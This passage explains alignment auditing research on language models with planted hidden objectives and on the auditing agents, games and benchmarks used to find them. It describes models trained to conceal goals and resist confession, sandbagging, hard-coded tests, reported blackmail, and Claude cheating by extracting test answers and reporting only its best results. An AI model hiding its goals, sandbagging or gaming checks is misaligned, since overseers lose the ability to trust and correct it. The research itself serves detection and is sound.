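# Samuel Marks on alignment auditing: testing auditors on AI models with known hidden flaws

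## What an alignment audit is and how an implanted flaw tests it

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for undesired goals, behaviours or tendencies. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents. The flaws that auditors look for range from flattery of users to a concealed aim that conflicts with the developer's. Unlike a test of skill, an audit examines what a model tends to do, including in situations that its developers did not think to try. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, audited Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025.

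Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has argued that auditing should become a field with measurable progress. He proposes that researchers deliberately plant a flaw in a model and that auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks came to auditing from interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. He worked on interpretability as a postdoctoral researcher under David Bau, according to *Sam Marks*, a profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. His team at Anthropic, Cognitive Oversight, aims to oversee AI systems by checking whether the processes behind their behaviour look suspicious, rather than whether the behaviour looks good, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*. One problem the team works on is how to detect that a model is lying when the answer alone does not reveal the lie.

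In September 2026, after a colleague publicly resigned from Anthropic, Marks wrote in a personal capacity that researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Developers who rely on such methods therefore have to check the model after training.

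### How good behaviour can have bad causes

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, described a classifier that he and his co-authors had built to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do well by using gender alone, and it mostly did. Tests on the same kind of data would not have revealed this. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

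The team then looked inside the classifier with sparse autoencoders. A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is another network that splits the activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it. Of the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, 55 seemed to concern gender. Switching off those 55 raised its accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the last layer on the same lopsided data raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

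Marks expected the same procedure to fail on harder cases. For example, if one model gives true answers and another gives the answers that clever people believe are true, a person may find the two models' features as hard to tell apart as their answers.

A language model could also hide a bad cause of good behavior more thoroughly than a classifier can. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it is certain it has a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, such as escape from the laboratory. Developers can write scenarios that appear to offer this opportunity, but the model may be waiting for evidence they cannot fake, so it acts as an aligned model would on every input they can produce. Its internal computation still differs from an aligned model's because it is working out whether it is being tested, and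 its conclusion affects what it does.

Marks reserves cognitive oversight, his term for looking at the causes of a model's behaviour, for situations where the behaviour itself stops being informative. Where inputs and outputs reveal a problem, he argues, ordinary training will probably fix it better than interpretability can. He notes that most people would choose an AI doctor who is right 99% of the time over a fully interpretable one who is right 95% of the time. Even with cognitive oversight, he expects that researchers will have to settle for ruling out "egregiously wrong reasons" instead of establishing the right ones. His team works on both white-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activations, and black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, for example by questioning it in clever ways.

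### The validation problem and the auditing game

Suppose an audit reports three flaws in a model. The auditors can try to reproduce each one and so estimate the audit's precision, the share of its findings that are real flaws. They cannot estimate its recall, the share of the model's real flaws that it found, because nobody has a complete list of them. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the auditors may have looked in the wrong places.

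Planting a flaw in a model gives researchers at least one flaw that they know an audit should find. They use the term model organism, borrowed from biology, for a model that they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that they can study it. In an auditing game, a red team builds a model organism and a blue team, which does not know the flaw, tries to find it. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) describes being able to measure recall, the share of flaws that an audit finds, as a particular advantage of this set-up. The measurement covers only the flaws that the red team planted, not any that arose by accident.

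Members of OpenAI's Clarity team played an early version of the game with image classifiers. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures that the network got wrong. In *Automating Auditing* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed a version for language models with three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave. An attacker modifies the model to violate this specification, aiming for the worst violation that the auditor will miss. The auditor then describes what is wrong, and the judge scores the description against what the attacker did.

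The judge can give an auditor partial credit. In one of Hubinger's worked examples, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of the political spectrum. The auditor notices only that the model talks about politics more than it should, and gets a medium-low score because it missed the bias. In another, the attacker tries to remove all of a model's knowledge of transformers, the network design behind language models. The auditor discovers that the model still understands a particular transformer and has lost only the word "transformer". The judge gives the auditor a high score because the attacker made a mistake.

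Hubinger wanted the game to put pressure on interpretability research. In open-ended exploration, researchers can choose the parts of a model that suit their tools, so their results show how well they can understand only some of it. When an opponent chooses where to hide a flaw, they also have to consider how much they would miss. For the same reason, he meant the auditor to have access to the model's internals but not to its training data or the original, unmodified model. He also hoped to eventually give the auditor's job to an AI system, which Anthropic has since done.

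### A model that aims to please reward models

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a full-scale game with a language model. The target model, the one under audit, had a hidden goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of refining language models, people rate a sample of answers and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores instead of human ratings, because people could not rate as many answers as training requires. The language model can exploit any mistake in the reward model. Flattery is a familiar example. The reward model learns to associate agreement with good ratings and scores agreeable answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the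 language model then learns that agreeing raises its score whether or not the user is right.

The biases in the test model were fictional. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The first was synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on invented documents that describe a behaviour or fact. Here the documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong, and for camelCase variable names in Python, a style that Python programmers avoid.

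In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on what it had read. They first trained it to imitate sample answers that exploited the biases, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting them. They left five biases out of this stage, so the model had read about those five but was never trained to exploit them.

The held-out biases test whether a model has learned a goal or only a collection of habits. A model that puts chocolate in a stew may just have a habit of adding chocolate. But habit does not explain why it would also exploit a bias it has encountered only in documents. More likely, it has learned to pursue high scores in general and uses the documents to work out how.

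The third stage taught the model not to confess. One of the invented biases ties this to the rest of the goal: according to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers which admit that flaws in training may have affected a model's behaviour. A model that pursues high scores thus has a reason to keep quiet about pursuing them. (This bias is probably also why the later replication counts 46 trained and five held-out biases, 51 in all, against 52 in the documents.)

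### The human game

In their March 2025 paper, Marks and colleagues reported that four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective. Between them, the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed.

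There were only four teams, and the losing team may have differed from the others in skill as well as in access. The researchers also couldn't run a fair test again with the same people, because they had heard the answer. Still, there is good reason to believe the data mattered, because the invented documents more or less state the model's secret, and an auditor who finds one has most of the solution. Developers who audit their own models also have the training data, but it is unlikely to include documents describing a goal that arose by accident. Hubinger's rule against showing the auditor any training data would have made the game much harder.

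Auditors could also reach the answer with interpretability tools, which could show that when the model added chocolate or misnamed a variable, it was representing the concept of reward-model bias, and that this concept influenced its output. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks considers this result a proof of concept for cognitive oversight, because it distinguishes one goal with many symptoms from many unrelated quirks. He adds that he and his colleagues did not show interpretability to be the most effective way to win, and that some behavioural techniques also worked well.

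Two of the behavioural techniques exploited a gap in the secrecy training. The model had learned to keep its secret when speaking as the assistant, so auditors had it write in another voice. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In third-person sampling, it completes a passage about the assistant, such as one that mentions the misplaced chocolate and stops just before naming the cause. User persona sampling revealed information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and third-person sampling did so in 11.4%. Sampling takes little compute, so even these low rates are useful. If samples are independent, a hundred at the lower rate give about a 70% chance of at least one leak, and twenty at the higher rate give about a 90% chance.

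Auditors did worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which Marks co-authored, a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The models stood in for AI systems that deliberately hide their abilities during tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. The blue team tried black-box methods, methods that use a model's internals and methods that involve further training, but could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. The three wins out of four in the first game involved only one flaw in one model, so they are a poor guide to how human auditors would do against a different flaw or model.

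### The replication on Llama

Outside researchers could not try their own tools on the original model. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues, again including Marks, released a replication with its training data. They built it on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download.

The group reused the invented documents but simplified the second stage by replacing reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. In each pair, the favoured answer exploited many of the applicable biases and the other exploited few. The model also came to exploit the held-out biases more, and it generalised better than a version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers. The group used preference pairs for the secrecy stage too. Claude devised conversations meant to extract a confession, and the group trained the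 model to favour replies that revealed nothing.

Before the secrecy stage, when a user asked why the model gave odds alongside percentages, the model confessed fully and explained reward-model bias. After that stage, when asked the same question, it said the format was helpful. Its confession rate under automated questioning fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the opening words of the model's reply.

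Persona-based questioning also almost stopped working. Both techniques often got the replicated model to confess before the secrecy training but hardly ever afterwards, even though that training had not included either of them. It is not clear why the replication differed from the original. The two models were built on different underlying models and trained differently. The original team also put a tag in front of each invented document to keep the model from revealing its goal when sampled from an empty prompt. The replication left out the tag, but that would be expected to make leaks more likely. People choosing audit tools therefore can't assume that a technique that works on one model organism will work on another with the same flaw.

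A white-box tool looked more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues took a ready-made sparse autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model and looked at which features were most active in the replicated model. One of these, feature 30277, fired where the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents. The autoencoder in the original game had an unusual advantage because it had been trained on those documents, but this one had not.

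But the group already knew what it was looking for. In the unmodified Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and to some writing about machine learning, so an auditor who didn't know the goal might well have overlooked it. The group did not run an auditing game on the replication and says it does not know whether the feature would have led a team to the goal.

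*Introspection Adapters* (2026) ran a further test on the replicated model, using a small add-on that trains a language model to report behaviours it has learned. Asked 100 general questions, the model with the add-on reported 16 of 52 behaviours (a recall of about 31%), including one it had acquired only by generalisation. It never reported that it was trying to obtain high scores from reward models, so an auditor who had to name the objective would have had only the reported behaviours as clues.

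### What the test model is good for, and what it cost

Marks thinks the original model is a good test, with reservations that he sets out in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. The model has a malign goal that it can state, but it does so only if an auditor finds a creative way to elicit it. Some of its bad behaviour comes purely from generalisation. The goal and the training that instilled it also resemble a realistic case, a model learning to exploit the process that grades it. The game needs no artificial rules, because auditors can still lose when allowed every black-box and white-box technique they have.

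But Marks notes that the training was complicated and left the model less coherent and generally stranger than a realistic one, in ways unrelated to the planted goal. No company would release it, regardless of its alignment. The invented documents reveal too much to an auditor who finds one or gets the model to recite it. The goal is also complicated enough to confuse the model itself, which sometimes treats a reward model as part of a language model instead of a separate model used in training. This makes scoring harder, because a garbled confession is harder to recognise as correct.

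Marks has estimated that the model took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, about 30% of which probably went into getting synthetic document fine-tuning to work. He guessed that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. When he wrote his 2025 post, he considered the model the only high-quality testbed for open-ended audits. A testbed is a target model or set of models with a fixed rule for scoring auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later released 56 models in *AuditBench*, a benchmark for audit tools.

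## Auditing agents and Marks's proposed measure of progress

Since human auditors differ in skill and can't replay a game once they know the answer, a fair comparison of audit tools would take many new teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes it as nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. Suppose a tool raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need more than 50 teams with the tool and as many without it.

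Auditing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out audit work on their own, remove this obstacle. Researchers can start any number of copies from the same state, with no exposure to the answer, then change one tool and compare success rates. Agents also reduce the large amount of time researchers spend on real audits. The Anthropic team, which included Marks, built three such agents.

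### The investigator

The first agent does the job of the human teams. It receives a target model and tools for talking to it, searching its training data and examining its activations. It forms a hypothesis, tests it and writes a report on the problem's root cause and the resulting behaviours. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the target told it to pack bottled water. A run takes three to eight hours, according to reading-group notes by Boyer (2025).

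The team tested the investigator agent on the reward-model game. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* explains that a run counted as a win if the agent discovered that the target knew about reward-model biases. Under realistic conditions, the agent won 13% of the time. It often stuck with an early idea. It also didn't read past the first page of search results and lost track of what it was doing in long investigations, which a human auditor would be less likely to do.

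The team then ran many investigators in parallel and gave their findings to another agent, which won 42% of the time. Boyer notes that this agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each run independently succeeds with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87^n, or about 75% for n = 10. The agent's 42% is about what four independent runs would give.

Correlated errors could explain some of the gap. For example, a faulty search tool could make whole batches of runs fail together, so that successes clustered in some sets of ten reports and were absent from others. But copies that start from the same state, face the same target and differ only by chance are independent in the sense the formula requires, and the 13% already reflects any blind spot they share.

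The bigger problem is probably choosing among hypotheses. On average, 1.3 of the ten reports are correct, so the pooling agent typically has to recognise one or two correct reports among the ten. This is harder if the wrong reports agree, and agents that stick with their first plausible idea may well stick with the same one. If the pooling agent also made discoveries itself, it must have passed over even more of the correct reports.

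These rates may also be too high, because the team used the same game to develop the investigator and to test it. The team did this because it had only one such game, though Marks calls the practice "obviously a massive no-no" in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He thinks audits are especially vulnerable to this problem because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis. For example, if a model sabotages the training of its successor, an auditor who suspects this can confirm it fairly easily. A researcher who knows the answer might therefore give it away by accident when writing the investigator's instructions. The team took measures against this, but it would need a fresh test model to find out whether they worked.

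The investigator had mixed success on Anthropic's released models. It found a feature related to misinformation in Claude Opus 4 and used it to make the model write fake news articles that the model would otherwise have refused. It also got harmful answers by writing the first words of the model's reply, or by claiming an academic or professional purpose. However, Maxim AI reports that the investigator found none of the subtler behaviours that Anthropic documented in Claude Opus 4, such as blackmail.

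### The evaluation builder

A researcher gives the second agent a written description of a behaviour of concern, and the agent builds a behavioural evaluation, which tests how often a model shows that behaviour. It plans the test, then uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and run it. In one example, its to-do list included generating pairs of requests, one framed as AI safety work and the other neutral, then writing code to collect and grade the answers.

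The team tested this agent on ten versions of Claude with hidden instructions to behave oddly. Kumar (2026) lists the instructions in *Automated AI Alignment Auditing*. One version flatters the user, one agrees with users who are wrong, and one defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Another never expresses worry about AI safety to anyone who claims to work at Anthropic. These quirks were easy to create because nobody had to train a model, but they resemble real flaws less than the reward-model goal does.

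A run succeeded if the finished evaluation could tell the odd model from an ordinary Claude. The team ran the agent five times on each model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, and 88% of the runs succeeded, or 44 of 50. The failures were mostly on three quirks:

- self-promotion, a slight bias in the model's own favour that stops short of lying;
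- hard-coding test cases, which means writing code that passes the tests on a hard problem without solving it;
- research sandbagging, which here means writing slightly worse code when the code is for an alignment evaluation.

If all six failures fell on these three, the agent succeeded in only nine of 15 runs on them.

This test sets a fairly low bar. An evaluation that separates a model with a strong quirk from one without it may still give a poor estimate of how often a real model misbehaves. Boyer lists weaknesses that would make the estimate poor, including small samples and unrealistic prompts. Giving the agent an example prompt that brought out the behaviour made its evaluations worse, perhaps because it then wrote too many variations on the example.

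Anthropic later released Bloom, an open-source pipeline that also generates evaluations from a description. Its instructions tell users to check a sample of the generated tests by hand before running them at scale.

### The red-teaming agent

The third agent looks for problems that nobody has specified. It receives a seed instruction (a short description of one way to probe a model) and holds a conversation with the target. It can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), invent tools for the target to use, write the start of the target's replies, and rewind to try a different message. It produces transcripts, which a person then has to read.

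The team tested the agent on the same ten quirky versions of Claude. For each version, the agent tried each of 255 seed instructions twice, and the team kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 conversations. The agent found seven of the ten quirks. It missed hard-coding and research sandbagging. The third quirk it missed was probably self-promotion, since VentureBeat reports that the agent struggled with the same quirks as the evaluation builder. With only conversation tools, the investigator also found seven of the ten quirks and missed hard-coding and research sandbagging.

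These failures have plausible explanations. The hard-coding model cheated only on hard problems, and the red-teaming agent's coding problems were not very hard. Sandbagging is difficult to detect in a single conversation because an auditor has to compare the code with what the model would have written for another purpose. Unfortunately, these two quirks are closer to what safety researchers worry about than flattery or a fondness for furniture.

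Some of the seven successes may also overstate the agent's ability. The agent sometimes got the target to disclose its hidden instructions rather than show the behaviour. That would not work on a flaw that came from training, because there would be no instructions to disclose.

Anthropic used the agent extensively in its audit of Claude Opus 4. Among other things, the agent brought out what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. When two copies of the model talk to each other, they very often end up in this state, expressing spiritual joy.

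### Petri

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool that works in a similar way. A user writes seed instructions, and an auditor model turns each one into a scenario and converses with the target over many turns. The auditor simulates the results of any tools the target uses and can roll the conversation back to try another route. A third model, the judge, then scores every transcript against the same rubric, so people don't have to read them all.

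Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. According to *Petri*, it brought out behaviours including deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Because these models had no planted flaws, the test could not measure recall. *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which Meridian Labs develops with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute and supplies with more than 170 seed instructions.

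Simulated scenarios look artificial, which is a weakness because a target that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic measured realism by showing a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use of Claude Code, and asking which was more realistic. In scenarios designed to tempt the target into cheating on a task, the judge chose the audit only 4.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the audit about 50% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8%. A more realistic setting helped less in very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, where the task itself made it clear that the scenario was a test.

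### A number for the field to raise

In the July work, the team ran the investigator many times with different sets of tools and measured how much each set raised its win rate. Marks thought this comparison was the most important part of the work, though most readers would overlook it. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, published on 4 August 2025, he argued that such measurements could give alignment auditing a number that researchers agree is worth raising, which the field lacked.

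Other parts of machine learning have numerical measures of progress. Architecture researchers try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and efficiency researchers try to make models run faster. Alignment researchers find it harder to say what would count as success. Marks imagines one explaining her work to an outsider. She says that models sometimes cheat on coding tasks and flatter users, and the outsider concludes that her job is to fix those two problems. She replies that they are test cases for a general solution. If a method fixed the cheating but not the flattery, she would need to know the details before calling it progress.

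Marks thinks this vagueness makes it hard for newcomers to know what to work on. Researchers can't measure how promising an approach is, so they argue about it and defer to a few prominent people who may be wrong. They may not learn whether a project succeeded until the paper is out and colleagues react.

He therefore proposes that the job of an alignment auditing researcher should be to build tools that improve the performance of auditing agents on a standard set of testbeds. He notes that most of these testbeds did not exist yet, that building good ones might take a lot of work and creativity, and that they would have to change as AI systems do. More cautiously, he says that agent performance has "the right shape to be a progress metric". The field would also need guidelines for getting the best performance from an agent without leaking the answer, and shared open-source agents to which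 anyone could add a new tool. Anthropic's AuditBench later supplied both a set of test models and an agent with interchangeable tools.

Marks illustrates his proposal with model diffing, where researchers develop ways to find the differences between two models, such as a model before and after some training. He expects them to say that they check whether a method works by trying it on some models and seeing whether the results look right. Under his proposal, they would instead give the method to an auditing agent as a tool and see whether the agent won more often.

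Training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in ways unrelated to code, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Marks suggests testing whether an agent discovers this more often when it can compare the model with an earlier version. The agent would also need ordinary tools, such as a search of the training data, so that researchers could tell whether the comparison added anything.

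The same test would work for methods that disturb a model's activations, for instance by adding random noise, in the hope that the model will reveal something it normally suppresses. Each method's inventors have measured it differently, so nobody can say which is best. Marks writes that good results with an auditing agent would probably persuade him and his colleagues to use these methods on new models before release.

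### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagreed strongly in the comments. He argued that great science produces new ways of seeing a subject, which nobody can score against the old ones. In his view, alignment is a problem partly because machine learning researchers pursue better numbers instead of deep explanations of how AI systems think. He thinks copying that approach would steer alignment researchers away from what they ought to contribute.

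Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. The physicists of 1945 proved that they understood the atom by producing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He conceded that a problem chosen in advance may stop mattering when the field changes its basic ideas. But this objection applies equally to problems without a numerical measure, because it is an objection to choosing problems in advance.

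Ngo answered that the larger an advance is, the harder it is to predict what it will solve. For example, predicting which biological puzzles the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He argued that if physicists had picked a metric after Galileo, they would have lost most of what followed, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. He also considered several of the problems on Marks's list healthy. In his view, junior researchers should be unsure what to work on in a confusing field, and the main skill they need to learn is judging research for themselves. He thought a bad metric was worse than none because it misleads them.

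Marks agreed with that last point, and said he was proposing one specific metric, the win rate of auditing agents, not calling for metrics in general. He had thought about it for a long time, and several technical advances had made it look feasible. He asked for arguments about whether this particular metric is a bad one.

Ngo did not give a detailed one, though he did write that proxies for alignment are bound to be bad because of the nature of the problem. This objection has some merit, since researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. In the July results, pooling ten reports also tripled the win rate, which shows that the rate can rise without anyone understanding models better. Marks's comparison avoids this problem by changing only the agent's tools, and a shared testbed would need the same rule.

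Marks also expects little deliberate gaming of the measure. He says people who work on perplexity could use tricks to lower it without making real progress, but they don't bother. That may not hold when AI agents do the research. For *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic had Claude agents develop ways to improve scores on tests for ten alignment failures. The company had learned that Claude can cheat at such work by extracting the test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results, so it had another model monitor about 1,600 transcripts for cheating.

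### Roger's case for better test models

Fabien Roger, another safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks that building good model organisms is the hardest and most valuable part of the work, and that the agents matter much less. In the original human game, researchers could get a reasonable idea of which methods worked by trying them on the model themselves, even though they knew the answer. He thinks full audits, by people or agents, are useful mainly as a final check.

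Marks expects a given method to succeed on a given model organism either almost always or almost never, so progress would come from finding a model on which every existing method fails, and then a method that clearly solves it. Raising an agent's win rate from 50% to 60% would matter far less. In work on AI capabilities, he says, researchers combine many small improvements, and a gain on one benchmark usually brings gains on others. He expects auditing to depend instead on separate tricks that each cover one kind of flaw.

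Marks agreed about the model organisms but defended the agents. With agents, a single researcher can run the game several times during a project to see whether the work is going well. Without that ability, Marks could not call game performance a progress metric. He also takes intermediate scores more seriously than Roger does, though he said he might change his mind if he thought about it more.

The July results give each of them some support. Two different agents found seven of the ten quirks and both missed hard-coding and sandbagging, which looks like Roger's pattern. But the investigator's 13% on the reward-model game falls between failure and success, and a researcher who tried the agent only a few times could easily have seen no wins. Small gains also take many runs to confirm. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% as reliably as in the human-team example would take about 390 runs with each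 set of tools, or at least 1,000 hours of agent time per set.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, broadly supported the proposal but worried that pursuing higher scores on today's models could leave the field with the wrong tools. Current AI systems are bad at keeping secrets, so simply talking to them in clever ways works well, but he does not expect that to work on the systems that concern him most. He also doubted that results from agents would always apply to people. A tool that saves an agent some effort or helps it notice something may greatly raise its win rate, even if a human auditor could have managed without the tool by working harder.

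## Which tools help an auditor find a hidden flaw

AuditBench, the benchmark Marks and colleagues released in 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to apply the measure he proposed. Sheshadri and colleagues have one auditing agent investigate many target models with planted flaws, vary only the agent's tools, and count how often it identifies the flaw.

### The 56 models

The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others need a particular context. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data.

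Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the team combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The first planting method was transcript distillation, in which the team trained the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was synthetic document fine-tuning, as in the reward-model game. For this, the team trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

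In the March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that at this point the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. The team therefore built an automated questioner to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the cleaned replies, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which used the cleaned replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and these models confessed less.

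The first KTO models were trained on faulty data. In about 11% of their training pairs, the "good" reply was really a user's message, so the models sometimes finished a reply and then invented the user's answer to it. The team noticed this after scanning about 11,000 audit transcripts, then retrained the models and reran every experiment. The results below come from the corrected models and differ slightly from those announced in March, when an agent with no special tools succeeded about 37% of the time.

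### What the tools achieved

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It can always chat with the target and add to its system prompt, and in most tests it gets one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it has to reduce its findings to ten guesses. The run succeeds if a classifier model labels any of the ten as a match for the planted behaviour. Each set-up gets 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 in total.

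This test is lenient. Nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without lowering the score, so it measures recall and almost entirely ignores precision. Some behaviours, like flattery, are also visible in ordinary replies, however well the model has learned not to confess to them. This helps explain how an auditor using only chat could succeed in more than a third of runs.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
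|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format. In user persona sampling, it writes the user's message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. These tools helped a lot when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results, but not when the agent had to think up the inputs itself. Part of the gain may come from the number of outputs the agent sees. Tool outputs don't count towards its 25,000-token limit, so with a helper it can see far more of the target's behaviour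 before reaching that limit.

The white-box tools were less useful. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the target's activations, such as the difference between its activations on an honest and a dishonest answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The team also tried sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict from an intermediate stage of its computation. On document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent transcript-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%.

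On the KTO models, agents with white-box tools did three to four percentage points worse on average than agents with chat alone. This is surprising because the secrecy training targeted questions and prefills, not tools that read activations. One might have expected white-box tools to keep working where black-box tools failed, which would have been a strong argument for them.

How the target model was trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO secrecy training. On this second group, the hardest, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

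### The model biased against AI regulation

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that asks general questions is therefore unlikely to see it. The agent that could only chat with the model found this bias in one of 16 runs on the document-trained version with supervised secrecy training.

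With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in eight. The tool runs the target on 50 generic prompts, lists the most active features and filters out those that concern only syntax or don't fit together. The remaining features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. These led the agent to question the target about AI policy until it found that the target was harsh on rules for AI in particular.

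Sparse autoencoders were not the best tool even here. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper in 15 each. This model was also one of the 12 the team used to tune its tools, so it is not a clean test of them. A better example, not among the 12, is the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Agents that used this tool with a helper found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

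Jumps from one success to 15 fit the all-or-nothing pattern in Roger's argument for better test models. An average such as 58.0% depends mostly on how many of the models a tool works on, and much less on how reliably it works on any one of them.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Before the full audits, the team ran a simpler test of each tool. They used the tool on a target model without an agent, and a classifier judged whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little or no help in the full audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to three causes.

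Agents often fail to use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours in document-trained models that the helper version reliably exposed. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

A noisy tool can harm an audit by drawing the auditor away from better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up themes from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They identified the flaw in the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the target, but their successes on the animal-welfare model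 fell from 60 runs to 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Steering the target towards honesty misled agents in a different way, because it often produced confessions to faults the target didn't have.

Agents can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target hard-codes test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target gets peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

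A stronger auditor would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that helpers may matter less as agents improve. The results therefore rank the tools only for a small model with a short budget. They also support Greenblatt's doubt that results from agents apply to people. The agent left a tool unused in two thirds of investigations, which a patient human auditor would be unlikely to do.

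### Why some flaws are harder to find

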